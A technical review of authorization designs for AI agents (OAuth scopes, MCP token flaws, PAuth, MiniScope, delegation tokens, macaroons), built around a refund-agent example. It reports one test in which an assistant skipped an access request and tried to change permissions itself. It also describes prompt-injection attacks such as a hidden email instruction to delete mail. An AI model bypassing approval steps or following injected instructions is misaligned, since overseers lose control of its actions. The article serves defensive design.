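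The 1,069 applications each requested between 1 and 32 permissions, out of more than 300 kinds. 48% requested User.Read, the most common permission, which gives access only to the signed-in user's profile. The similarly named User.Read.All gives access to the profile of everyone in the organisation. Applications with similar purposes requested very different numbers of permissions. Nearly 40% of the AI translation apps requested only one, while others requested between 10 and 20. Some of these others may offer more functions, but the spread suggests that an operator who compares products could often find one with narrower access.

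To find unusual requests, Longo and colleagues sorted the applications into 24 topics by their descriptions and ran three statistical methods within each topic. All three methods flagged the same 139 applications, or 13%. These applications requested different access from similar ones, and some requested too little. Also, if every meeting assistant asks for more than it needs, none of them stands out. The 13% therefore doesn't measure how many applications are over-privileged, although they did find many that requested broad access across a whole organisation, such as reading and writing its entire staff directory.

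Since mid-2025, Microsoft's default settings have required an administrator to approve outside applications. That moves the decision to someone who may understand it better, but the administrator still has to find out what each application requests.

### Flaws in how servers issue tokens

A narrow scope is little help if an attacker can obtain his own token. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such weaknesses in servers on the public internet. Of the 7,973 live MCP servers they found, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without authentication, 2,428 used OAuth, and the rest relied on fixed keys. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database, which gave any caller more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers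 and addresses.

They then tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail, using their own accounts, and confirmed 325 flaws. Every server had at least one.

| Flaw | Servers (of 119) | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Registration accepts any return address | 114 | An attacker has the authorization code sent to his own server |
| PKCE missing or weakened | 81 | An attacker who intercepts a code can exchange it |
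| Consent page hides the return address | 72 | The user can't see that the code will go to the wrong program |
| Return address poorly checked | 28 | An attacker substitutes his own address in a genuine link |
| Code works more than once | 6 | An attacker reuses an old code |

The first flaw comes from dynamic client registration, which lets a program register itself with an authorization server on the spot. Servers support this because they can't know every agent application in advance. But an attacker can use it to register an application whose return address is his own server. He sends the victim a link to the genuine sign-in page, the victim approves, and the authorization code goes to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. PKCE does not stop this, because the attacker started the process and knows the secret. The refund agent's narrow scopes would not help either, because the attacker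 writes the link and can ask for whatever the victim is able to approve.

The 119 servers are not a representative sample of all MCP servers. Zhou and colleagues tested only servers with dynamic registration, and strict company controls kept them from testing another 316, which were probably among the safer ones. Weak OAuth is also common outside MCP. They cite an earlier study in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat open. But a flaw in 114 of 119 servers is too common to blame on individual carelessness, and suggests that developers copied a convenient default.

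The July revision addresses part of this by deprecating dynamic registration, which still works for now, in favour of client ID metadata documents (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An application then identifies itself by a web address where its maker publishes a description, including the permitted return addresses. The authorization server can check who controls that web address, but it still can't tell which program on a user's own computer is waiting for the code. For applications that run there, *Security Best Practices* therefore calls for the consent page to show the return address and a warning. Existing servers stay exposed until their operators make the change.

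### Salesloft Drift: scopes after a theft

A token's scopes determine what an attacker can do with it if it is stolen. In August 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens from Salesloft, whose product Drift puts a chat agent on a company's website and connects it to the systems where the company keeps its customer records. Drift held tokens for many organisations, and between 8 and 18 August the attackers used them to export records from customers' Salesforce systems. Google's threat intelligence team, which investigated the theft, counted more than 700 organisations as potentially affected.

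The usual checks could not stop this because the tokens were genuine, the attackers presented them to the service they were valid for, and they asked for records that Drift had permission to read. The attackers did not have to deceive a language model or a user. Short expiry times would not have helped much against attackers who also held refresh tokens. The access ended on 20 August, when Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens, which also disconnected customers whose data the attackers had not accessed.

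Scopes did affect how much each victim lost. Drift also had an email product, and the attackers used its tokens to read a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. According to Google, they could reach only mailboxes that someone had specifically connected to Drift. In Salesforce, they could reach whatever each customer had allowed Drift to read. They searched the exported records for passwords and keys to other systems, which people paste into support requests. A scope that only lets an application read support requests can therefore give an attacker access to other systems if the text contains a password. Parkinson and colleagues' definition of effective authority, which counts every credential that an agent can reach, also applies to a thief.

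If a thief stole the refund agent's token, he could read 200,000 customers' orders and issue refunds, but he could not access the payroll table or delete anything. With the service account's password, he could do all of these things. For the shop, that protection is probably worth the cost of building the order service. But a scope limits only what one token opens, so a supplier that holds tokens for 700 customers puts all 700 at risk, however narrow each token is.

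### Tasks that suit scoped grants

Scoped grants work best with services that offer many narrow scopes. Google Chat, for instance, has separate scopes for messages, spaces and membership. If a service offers one scope for everything, OAuth still replaces the password with a token the owner can revoke, but it hardly limits what the agent can do.

The agent's work should also need the same operations each time. The refund agent performs the same few steps for nearly every complaint, so the manager can approve two scopes once. A coding assistant whose tasks vary needs either a broad grant or repeated requests for more access. OAuth also takes time to set up. According to the MCP project's release post, developers who adopt the protocol spend most of their integration time on authorization. That time is easier to justify for an agent that will do the same job 20,000 times a year than for one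 that will do it once.

The third condition is that someone who can judge the request is present. A person who connects an assistant to her own calendar knows what she wants it to do, and the consent page appears while she is thinking about it. An agent that works overnight relies on an earlier approval. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that agents may continue long after the user's last action, so the July revision explains how a client can ask for refresh tokens. The authorization server decides whether to issue them. If it does, the refund agent can keep issuing refunds for months after one click by the support manager, until someone revokes the grant.

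## Permission for one task or transaction

With the scope refunds.create, the refund agent can refund any order, for any amount the order service accepts. For the broken lamp, the support manager might want to allow only one refund of at most £40 on order 8841. An ordinary scope names the operation (creating a refund) and leaves the agent to choose the arguments (the order number and the amount).

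*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that common toolkits for building agents, including LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, let a developer choose which tools to give an agent but don't, by default, check the arguments of each call against what the agent is allowed to do.

The order service can refuse refunds above the price paid, but that rule is the same for every task. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that caps its agent's payments at $500. If a user asks the agent to pay $100, the cap alone would still let it pay $499.

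### Putting the arguments in the grant

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, added a field to OAuth for such details. The field, authorization_details, carries a list of objects in JSON, a common text format for structured data. A typical use is permission to transfer €45 to one merchant. For the lamp, the shop could define its own type of request:

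```json
{
  "type": "refund",
  "actions": ["create"],
  "identifier": "order-8841",
  "maxAmount": {"currency": "GBP", "amount": "40.00"}
}
```

Every object needs a type. The standard defines the fields for actions and the identifier, while the shop added maxAmount itself. The authorization server must refuse a request that contains an unknown field or an invalid value, so if the application misspells maxAmount, it gets an error instead of a refund permission without a limit.

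The consent page shows the manager the order and the amount. If she agrees, the authorization server either writes the details into the token or supplies them when the order service queries it about the token. Besides running its usual token checks, the order service confirms that the agent's request is to create a refund on order 8841, in pounds, for no more than 40.

The order service can't check these details if they don't reach it. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user approves sending one summary to Alice, but the system turns this into a general permission to send mail. The mail service validates the credential correctly, but it would also deliver the summary to Bob.

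A single object grants every combination of the values it lists. Suppose the shop's format allowed several orders in one object, and the agent needed to refund order 8841 but only read order 9002. An object that listed both orders and both actions would let the agent refund both orders. The application should instead send two objects, one for each order.

The agent may not know the order number when it requests permission. The standard lets the authorization server fill in missing details. For example, an application can request permission to read a medical record, and the user picks the record on the consent page. The manager could pick the lamp order the same way.

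These requests will be harder for agents to use than scopes. Each service defines its own types, and the standard has no way to publish a description of them, as Zehavi (2026) points out in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*. An application's developer therefore has to arrange with the service beforehand how to build a valid request. Zehavi's draft would add such descriptions and an error message that lists the missing details. There is also no standard way to determine whether one request covers more than another. If the agent later requests a slightly different refund, the shop needs its own rules to decide whether the manager must approve again.

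The manager would see a consent page for each of the 20,000 complaints a year. Sharma and colleagues object that this amounts to confirming every call. But the standard also lets an authorization server issue these tokens under a policy, without asking a person each time. The shop could write an ordinary program that identifies the customer from her signed-in account, finds her latest order and requests permission to refund up to its price. The text of the complaint would not affect the grant. A hidden instruction could then lead the agent to misuse at most £40 in the lamp task, compared with £10 million under refunds.create.

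### MiniScope: the smallest set of scopes for a plan

A personal assistant connected to Gmail, Slack and Dropbox does different jobs from day to day, unlike the shop's agent. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) works out which scopes such an assistant needs for each request.

MiniScope starts from the vendor's documentation, which lists the scopes that allow each method (a single type of call to the service). It places a scope below any other scope that allows all of its methods and more. This containment order sometimes contradicts the scopes' names. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading events sounds broader than the one for reading public events, but it allows fewer methods.

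When the user asks for something, the agent submits a plan that lists the calls it intends to make. Picking the narrowest scope for each call does not always give the smallest total, because several scopes may allow the same call, as they do for 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods. MiniScope therefore solves a small optimization problem. Let x(v) be 1 if it selects scope v and 0 if not, and let cost(v) be the number of methods that v allows. The solver minimizes

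∑ cost(v) · x(v), over all scopes v,

on the condition that at least one selected scope allows each call in the plan.

This total counts a method twice if two selected scopes both allow it, so the set with the lowest total may not allow the fewest methods. Suppose a plan needs methods A and B. One scope allows A and three lookups, another allows B and the same three lookups, and a third allows A, B and four other methods. The first two together allow five methods, but the solver counts eight and picks the third scope, which allows six. An operator can replace the formula for the total. Xu also notes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the smallest set is unique.

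If the agent's plan needs scopes that the user hasn't granted, MiniScope prompts her to allow them once, for the session, or always. It keeps her real credentials, gives the agent only a session token, and checks each call against the granted scopes before passing it on. In one example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains a hidden instruction to delete the email afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope prompts the user for full access to Gmail, which gives her a chance to notice that something is wrong.

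Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real applications with between 32 and 247 methods each, using requests written by a language model. Given the same plans and lists of scopes, three commercial models, including GPT-5, made the same choices as MiniScope in 70% to 83% of cases, and two open models did so in 20% to 34%. Because MiniScope's choices were the standard, no model could have scored higher than it. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to an agent's running time compared with running it without any checks, not counting the time a user takes to answer. On tasks that involved several applications, it took 5.2 seconds on average, compared with 20.5 seconds when GPT-5 chose the scopes.

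They also applied the solver to the connectors through which ChatGPT and Claude reach other services, and found that six requested more permissions than their listed functions needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector was listed as only reading emails but requested permission to change and delete them. Its scopes allowed 50 methods, when 32 would have been enough. These figures date from late 2025, so the companies may have changed the connectors since.

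MiniScope doesn't limit a call's arguments, and Zhu and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that change only those arguments. For the lamp refund, it would select orders.read and refunds.create, the two scopes the manager has already chosen, and the agent could still refund any order. Zhu and colleagues say an extension could restrict a Slack message to one recipient, but they keep permissions coarse so that users don't face constant questions.

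### PAuth: checking the call against the task

PAuth, the system in *Beyond OAuth*, derives the permitted arguments from the user's words. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of her Citi credit card balance from her Chase bank account, and the balance is $400.

1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent can't change it.
2. Chase's own language model translates the task into a short program. The model sees the task and a description of the available tools, but no web pages or emails.
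3. Ordinary code keeps only the part of the program that determines Chase's call. The result, which Sharma and colleagues call a slice, is a transfer to Citi of the Citi balance divided by four.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 in a signed record, or envelope, which also shows which request produced the figure.
5. The agent asks Chase to transfer $100 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, computes 400 / 4 = 100 and makes the payment.

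If the agent asks to send $101, or to send $100 to anyone else, the request doesn't match the slice, and Chase refuses it unless the user approves that particular payment. A general transfer scope would have allowed both requests.

A slice can also contain conditions. In a shopping example, the user wants the cheapest item under $80. The bank pays only if signed records from the shop show that the item cost less than $80, that the agent added it to the cart and that the payment equals the cart's total.

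Sharma and colleagues built the AuthBench benchmark from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for testing prompt injection, and added five shopping tasks. AuthBench has 100 legitimate tasks and 634 adversarial calls, which change an amount or recipient, use a tool the task doesn't need, or skip a condition. PAuth accepted all 100 tasks and blocked all 634 calls. For each blocked call, the server asked the user whether to allow it, so the result assumes that she would have said no.

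The 100 tasks that PAuth accepted had been reworded. It accepted only 71 of them in their original wording. The other 29 left something out or referred to another document. One, for example, was to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels" on Slack. Each of the 29 led to a question for the user.

The main running cost is the translation in step 2, at $0.002 to $0.038 per task for each server, depending on the model. For 20,000 complaints a year, that would be $40 to $760 per server. The engineering would cost far more, because each service needs either PAuth installed or a trusted program in front of it to hold the OAuth tokens and check the calls.

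### Whether finer scopes can suffice

Sharma and colleagues argue that finer scopes can never close the gap. There are too many combinations of arguments, amounts vary continuously, and some values don't exist until the agent has begun the task.

The number of combinations is a problem only for scopes with fixed names, such as transfer_up_to_500, because a bank would need a separate name for each combination of payee and limit. A Rich Authorization Request has fields for these values, so a single refund type can specify any amount and any order from the 200,000 customers.

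A grant can't specify in advance a value that is computed during the task. For example, nobody can write $100 into a grant before Citi has reported the balance. The user could approve a ceiling of $150, but this allows the agent $50 more than it needs. Or the agent could read the balance under a read-only grant and then request the exact amount. Zhou and Zhang recommend authorizing limited exploration first in other tasks too. The second request requires another approval, unless a policy allows the authorization server to issue the token.

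A service can also compute limits from its own data. The order service can reject any refund above the price paid without needing a list of amounts. For the lamp, this rule and an order number are enough. PAuth's advantage is clearest when the amount depends on another company's data, the permission must be exact, and the user wants to approve the task only once. That is a much narrower claim than saying finer permissions can never work.

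### What PAuth assumes

PAuth assumes that the task is unambiguous, but people often give ambiguous instructions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example "Handle my travel", which sets no spending limit and leaves open whether the agent may buy a nonrefundable ticket. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and suggest that the agent rewrite the task with the missing details highlighted. The user then has to review the new text carefully. The agent may have taken a highlighted email address from an attacker's document, and the address would become part of the permission unless the user noticed it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly warns that a manipulated prompt could lead PAuth to authorize more than the user intended.

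The refund agent's instructions come from strangers, so if the shop submitted a customer's complaint as the task, the customer would be writing her own permission. A member of staff, or a program that doesn't rely on the complaint's text, would have to write the task instead, such as "refund order 8841 in full".

PAuth also relies on servers to report their own data truthfully. Chase has to trust the balance Citi reports, which is reasonable for two banks but less so for an unfamiliar online shop. The servers receive the full text of the task, including parts that concern other companies.

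Finally, each server's language model has to translate the task correctly. Sharma and colleagues argue that a mistake would nearly always lead to an unnecessary question and not a harmful payment, because a wrong rule is unlikely to match an attacker's call by chance. One of their examples suggests a weakness in this argument. A user asks the agent to refund "that 10.00 I just got from my friend". The resulting slice allows a payment of 10.00 to the sender of the first recent incoming payment of that amount, without checking that the sender is the friend. If a stranger had also just sent 10.00, the bank might authorize a refund to the stranger and question the one to the friend. An attacker could arrange this by sending the money, so a wrong rule can match a wrong payment without any coincidence. The loss in this example would be small, and the attacker would only get his own 10.00 back.

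### What AuthBench can show

AuthBench shows that the matching works when the slice is right. Sharma and colleagues tried four models, and all four correctly translated every task they received, although three saw only part of the benchmark. Two of the paper's authors also checked the slices for all 100 tasks by hand. Once a slice is correct, a call with a different recipient can't match it, so the 634 blocked calls follow almost directly from the design, as did Hagverdiyev's result of zero.

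The benchmark is much weaker evidence of how often PAuth would work for ordinary users. Sharma and colleagues knew what the system needed when they reworded the tasks, and they call the tasks "favorable". Even if the 100 tasks were a random sample of real requests, zero failures would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%. The 29 tasks that needed rewording are probably better evidence of everyday use, though researchers wrote those too.

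An independent test would use instructions from real users, and someone else would decide in advance which effects each instruction permits. Zhou and Zhang recommend accepting any plan that stays within those limits, and also testing timeouts, simultaneous requests and withdrawn permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also recommends measuring wrongly refused calls, delays and the burden on users. AuthBench covers little of this, and Sharma and colleagues leave some of it to the servers. For example, PAuth doesn't stop an agent from repeating an authorized call in another session.

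### Permission that works once

A limit on the amount of a transaction doesn't limit how many times the token can be used. In an example by Lodderstedt and colleagues, the token is valid for an hour, and none of the standard's common fields limits how often an application can use it. If the order service checked only the details in the token, the refund agent could refund £40 on order 8841 several times within the hour.

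The service therefore has to keep a record of what the agent has already done. *Agenra* (2026) describes a language for writing agents' permissions that uses counters for this. The user's permissions and the application's own limits have separate counters, and an action has to satisfy both. If the user allows two emails but the application allows one, the system rejects the second.

Counting uses of a permission gets harder when several agents share it or a reply goes missing. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who authorizes the purchase of one item. If two agents each have permission to buy one, they can buy two without either exceeding its own limit. The system can prevent this by checking the remaining allowance and reserving it in a single step, so that two agents can't both use it.

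If a purchase request times out, the agent doesn't know whether it went through and may buy a second item by trying again. Programmers usually give each request an identifier that stays the same on every attempt, so the service can recognize a repeat. An agent may defeat this if it changes its plan after the timeout, for instance by splitting a £40 refund into two of £20 with new identifiers. A running total of refunds on each order would be safer for the shop, because it doesn't depend on how the agent labels its requests.

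In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, applies single-use permission to requests for access. In an early test, his team's assistant could file access requests for a dashboard. When a tester mentioned a deadline and an absent owner, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly.

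In Vuppala's hypothetical example of the design he now recommends, an employee called Emily confirms a single request to view one dashboard. That permission works only once and expires if the agent doesn't use it. If the reply gets lost and the agent resends the request, it receives the original tracking number, and the system doesn't create a second request. A different dashboard needs a new confirmation. A separate service grants access after the responsible person approves, and the agent has no credential to do so itself. Vuppala reports no measurements, but the design needs little beyond existing standards and a record of requests.

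### Where it is worth the cost

Permission for a single transaction works best when someone can state the important arguments before the agent acts, and when a wrong argument would do serious harm.

| Task | What the permission can fix | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Payment or refund | Recipient or order, maximum total | Whether the recipient deserves the money |
| Change of access | Person, resource and level of access | Whether the person should have access |
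| Message to an outsider | Recipient and attachments | What the agent writes |
| Open-ended research | Perhaps a budget or a list of sources | Nearly everything the agent will look up |

Payments and access changes have few arguments, and mistakes can be expensive. The shop does most of the extra work once. It has to define the refund type, add the checks to the order service and write the program that requests each token. The agent can keep orders.read for looking things up, but a limit on refunds doesn't narrow what it can read.

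A leak through a message can't be undone, so it helps if the permission fixes the recipient and leaves the wording free. A Rich Authorization Request can do this if the mail service defines a suitable type. PAuth is a poor fit because it treats anything a language model composes as a value that no server can predict. If it applied that rule to the body of an email, the server would have to ask the user about every message the agent wrote.

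None of these methods suits open-ended research. An agent investigating why customers return lamps may begin with complaints, move on to suppliers and end with delivery routes, with each result determining the next query. Requiring permission for each query would stop the agent dozens of times, usually for a harmless read. The shop would do better to give it broad read access to data that it can safely see, with no ability to write data or send anything out.

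## Delegated identity

The limits described so far are the same for every employee who uses the refund agent. Suppose the shop has 200,000 customers and assigns 5,000 to each of its 40 support employees. One of them, Joan, starts the agent each morning to work on her customers' complaints. Joan herself can open only her own customers' orders, but the agent's scope, orders.read, covers everyone's. She could therefore see the orders of her colleagues' customers by asking the agent about them, which would make the agent a confused deputy. Delegated identity lets the order service check what Joan may do as well as what the agent may do.

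### Four ways to identify an agent

An agent can use a shared service account, have its own identity, impersonate the person it works for, or act as that person's delegate.

| Arrangement | Whom the order service sees | Customers within reach when Joan uses the agent | Name in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | An account that several programs use | 200,000 | The account |
| Agent's own identity | The refund agent | 200,000 | The agent |
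| Impersonation | Joan | 5,000 | Joan |
| Delegation | The refund agent, acting for Joan | 5,000, if the service checks Joan's rights | Both |

Giving the agent its own identity is better than using a shared account, because the shop can see which requests came from the agent and can switch it off without stopping other programs. But the agent works for all 40 employees, so its own rights have to cover all their customers.

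*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, explains how the last two arrangements, impersonation and delegation, differ. A service that receives an impersonation token can't distinguish the agent from Joan. With delegation, the agent keeps a separate identity, and the service can identify it as acting for her.

Impersonation can limit the agent's access just as well, since an impersonation token can also be narrow or short-lived. But it prevents the shop from treating Joan and the agent differently. If Joan may refund up to £500 at her discretion, so may the agent. If a customer later disputes a refund, the log doesn't show which of them made it.

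### Exchanging one token for another

An application can obtain a delegation token in four steps:

1. Joan signs in to the agent's application, which receives a token that identifies her (the subject token).
2. The application sends this token to the authorization server, together with one that identifies the agent (the actor token). It also specifies the service and the scopes it wants.
3. The authorization server checks both tokens against its policy and issues a new token for the order service.
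4. The application attaches the new token to the agent's requests.

Decoded, the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://orders.shop.example",
  "exp": 1791363600,
  "scope": "orders.read refunds.create",
  "sub": "joan@shop.example",
  "act": {"sub": "refund-agent"}
}
```

The first three fields, or claims, give the issuer, the audience and the expiry time. The sub claim (for "subject") identifies Joan, and the act claim (for "actor") identifies the agent.

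The actor token is optional, and an application that omits it can only get an impersonation token. Even if the application sends both tokens, the authorization server's policy determines whether the new token contains an act claim. The shop should therefore decode a real token and check it for an act claim, rather than assume that token exchange provides delegation.

Joan's subject token can also contain a may_act claim, which identifies who is allowed to act for her. If the claim lists only the refund agent, the authorization server can refuse when the shop's newsletter tool gets hold of the token and tries to exchange it. The claim doesn't limit what the refund agent may do once it acts for Joan. Jones and colleagues warn that if the authorization server doesn't check which application is requesting the exchange, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.

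### The intersection rule

The order service should allow a request only if Joan may make it, the agent may make it and the current grant covers it. If P is the set of operations open to the person, A the set open to the agent, and G the set in the grant, then

effective authority = P ∩ A ∩ G.

| Request | Joan may | Agent may | Grant covers it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the lamp order, which belongs to one of Joan's customers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
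| Read the order of a colleague's customer | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Close the account of one of Joan's customers | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Send one of Joan's customers a voucher | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

The order service has to compute this intersection, because the token contains Joan's name and two scopes but not her list of customers or the agent's other permissions. Jones and colleagues define how a token records the two parties and leave the access policy to whoever runs the system. The service has to look up which employee each customer belongs to and compare that employee with the sub claim. If it checks only the scopes, the agent can still reach 200,000 customers, and the shop gains only a better log.

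If the order service does make the comparison, the agent can reach only 5,000 customers. At £50 per order, the most it could wrongly refund falls from £10 million to £250,000. A hidden instruction to fetch last month's orders would still work, but it would return only orders from Joan's customers.

The agent also loses some useful access. The relative who bought the lamp as a gift has about a one in 40 chance of being Joan's customer, so the agent will usually need a colleague's help to find that payment. The shop must also keep the assignments up to date when employees are on holiday. The application should hold a token only for the employee who started the task. If it stores tokens for all 40 employees and the agent can choose among them, the agent can reach every customer again.

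If the customer signed in to the shop before she complained, the shop could name her instead of Joan in the sub claim of the token the agent uses for lookups. The agent could then read only that customer's orders, though it would need a different token to issue the refund.

### Cross-app access

Joan also uses software from other companies, such as the help desk where complaints arrive. Normally, she and her 39 colleagues would each go through the OAuth consent steps to connect the agent to it. The shop's identity provider, the system through which its staff sign in, is not involved in these connections and has no record of them.

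Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, describe an arrangement called cross-app access, in which the identity provider approves the connection:

1. Joan signs in to the agent's application through the identity provider, which gives the application a signed statement of who she is.
2. The application returns this statement to the identity provider and asks for access to the help desk. The identity provider checks the rules that the shop's administrator has set. If they permit the connection, it issues a signed grant addressed to the help desk's authorization server. In the draft's examples, the grant lasts five minutes.
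3. The application presents the grant to the help desk's authorization server. That server checks the signature, the addressee, the expiry time and whether this is the application named in the grant, and then finds Joan's account.
4. The authorization server applies the help desk's own rules, which may narrow the scopes or refuse the request. If it accepts, it issues an access token.

Joan never sees a consent page. The help desk still issues its own tokens, so the identity provider can't force it to grant access.

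The grant identifies Joan and the application, but the act claim is optional, and the draft doesn't define how an identity provider should process an actor token. Parecki and colleagues caution against using the application's identity in place of the actor's. If one application runs several agents, the help desk's log may not show which agent made a request.

Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an MCP extension based on this draft, became stable in June 2026 and is off by default. According to the Model Context Protocol project, Okta was the first identity provider to support it, the clients Claude and Visual Studio Code have added it, and Asana, Figma, Supabase and four other companies support it on their servers.

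Atlassian, whose version is in private beta, found that matching users across systems is difficult, because one system may identify a person by email address and another by an internal number. Mismatches are dangerous because, as Anthropic points out in its guide for server developers, anyone who runs an identity provider can put any email address in a signed statement. An attacker could set one up and claim to be Joan. The help desk should therefore tie the shop's workspace to one registered issuer and look for Joan only among that workspace's members.

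### Central control and individual consent

With individual consent, the shop relies on 40 people to judge lists of scopes, and some may connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. Posta, Pathan and Kobler, in *Agentgateway now supports ID-JAG and MCP Enterprise Managed Auth*, call asking each user "the wrong model" for a company and want administrators to manage access centrally. Pathan works for Okta, which sells identity providers, but the argument is sound for records that belong to the employer. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, adds that access can then change with an employee's groups and roles when she joins, changes department or leaves.

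When an employee's access is revoked at the identity provider, access tokens already issued stay valid, so their lifetime determines how long the employee keeps access. Anthropic notes this about a variant in which Claude signs the statements itself, but it applies to any service that accepts a token until it expires. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* therefore overstates the effect of revocation when it says that it is immediate in all clients. In Parecki and colleagues' examples, access tokens last 24 hours. If the shop dismissed Joan at nine in the morning, her agent could go on reading help desk messages until nine the next day.

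With one-hour tokens, the delay would be about an hour. Joan wouldn't have to sign in more often, because the application can renew its access without asking her. The draft advises services not to issue refresh tokens in this arrangement, so each renewal depends on a recent grant from the identity provider. This improves on a grant that can last for months after one click.

Removing the consent page also removes the choices people made on it. According to WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, these include the account, the workspace and the scopes. The server now has to infer them from the claims in the grant. InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* (2026) describes the aim as letting users sign in once, with no further setup. But an administrator who enables a server for a group enables it for everyone in that group. If the shop connects seven services for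 each of its 40 employees, and each employee's agent needs two, 200 of the 280 connections are unnecessary. Each is another place that a hidden instruction could make the agent take data from or send it to.

For a company's own records, central approval is probably the better default if the administrator keeps the groups small and starts with read-only scopes. It works less well for decisions that affect Joan personally, such as whether an agent may send messages in her name. The shop can let the identity provider approve the connection and still ask Joan to confirm those actions. For consumer products, the Model Context Protocol project itself considers individual consent ideal.

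### Proving which program is asking

The act claim is only as reliable as the authorization server's evidence that the refund agent made the request. That evidence is often a secret in a settings file, and any program that can read the file can copy it. Workload identity replaces the stored secret with a credential that the infrastructure gives to a running program. SPIFFE is an open standard for such credentials. SPIRE, which implements the standard, checks facts about the program, such as which user account runs it, then issues a short-lived signed identity document and renews it automatically.

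An authorization server can also tie an access token to a private key that the program holds, so someone who steals only the token can't use it. This would have helped against the Salesloft Drift thieves unless they had also obtained the keys. When Dantuluri and Sundi tested this protection, an attacker could still use a stolen token by also presenting the victim's identity document.

Workload identity doesn't reveal whether the model has been misled. If the agent follows a hidden instruction in the lamp message, the request still comes from the genuine refund agent.

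### Passing work to another agent

Suppose the lamp complaint is in Polish. The refund agent passes it to a translation agent, which needs to read the order to get the product name right. The refund agent's application can exchange its token for a new one whose act claim identifies the translation agent. A second act claim nested inside the first identifies the refund agent, so the token records the whole chain.

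This record doesn't limit anyone's authority. Jones and colleagues require services to base their decisions only on the token's main claims and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information. The order service therefore won't check whether the refund agent was allowed to do what the translation agent now requests. The authorization server has to check this when it issues the new token. If G₁ is the refund agent's grant and G₂ the translation agent's, it should ensure that

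G₂ ⊆ G₁.

The token exchange standard doesn't require this. Suppose the translation agent also works for the finance department and can read payroll records. An authorization server that checked only the translation agent's own rights could issue a token with more authority than the refund agent had.

Macaroons, a token format from 2014, let any holder add restrictions that later holders can't remove. They use a function called HMAC, which turns a key and a text into a short code. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. If the order service has a secret key K, and id is the token's identifier, the codes are

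s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂).

The order service gives the refund agent the identifier id, the restriction c₁ ("Joan's customers only") and the code s₁. The refund agent's application adds the restriction c₂ ("read order 8841 only"), computes s₂, and passes id, both restrictions and s₂ to the translation agent. To remove c₂, the translation agent would need s₁, which it never received. When the token comes back, the order service recomputes the codes from K, compares the last one with s₂ and checks that the request satisfies both restrictions.

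The application can add restrictions to the token without contacting the authorization server. But the refund agent still holds the broader token and could pass that on instead. Ordinary code should add the restrictions, because if the model chooses them, anyone who controls the model can choose them too. Even if the refund agent passes on the broader token, the translation agent is still bound by c₁, because the refund agent never had s₀.

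### Unfinished standards

Operators who want products from different companies to follow the same rules for agents have few finished standards to build on. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, has completed token exchange, but cross-app access is still a draft. The IETF's OAuth working group has adopted the draft, and Parecki and colleagues last revised it on 21 May 2026. IETF drafts last at most six months unless renewed, so this version expires on 22 November.

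Two further drafts come from individuals rather than a working group. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) argues that existing standards have no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a person across different kinds of token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan et al., 2026) finds a similar gap for chains of actors and proposes six ways to fill it, which differ in part in how much of the chain they disclose. The drafts expire on 1 November and 17 December, respectively. A company can use nested act claims today, but it can't count on another company's service to preserve or check them in the same way.

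### A gap analysis of multi-agent systems

In a paper dated 31 August 2026, Dantuluri and Sundi examined whether existing tools can control agents that pass work to one another. They considered four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains extra permissions through prompt injection, and a compromised helper agent. From these they derived eight requirements, including that every action be traceable to a person's grant and that the decision be made outside the model.

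They first wrote a simple system in which all agents share one broad token and the model decides what is permitted. All four attacks inevitably succeeded because the system had no checks outside the model. They then examined real tools, running LangGraph with a script in place of the model, inspecting the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and reading MCP's authorization specification. MCP did better than the three toolkits, mainly because its tokens work only at the server they were issued for, but it doesn't narrow authority when one agent passes work to another.

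Dantuluri and Sundi also rated nine standards against the requirements and found that none met all eight. On three of the requirements, four of the standards complement one another:

| Standard | Traces authority to a person | Allows authority only to shrink | Ties a token to its holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Yes | Partly | No |
| SPIFFE/SPIRE | Partly | No | Yes |
| Macaroons | Yes | Yes | Partly |
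| MCP authorization | Partly | No | Partly |

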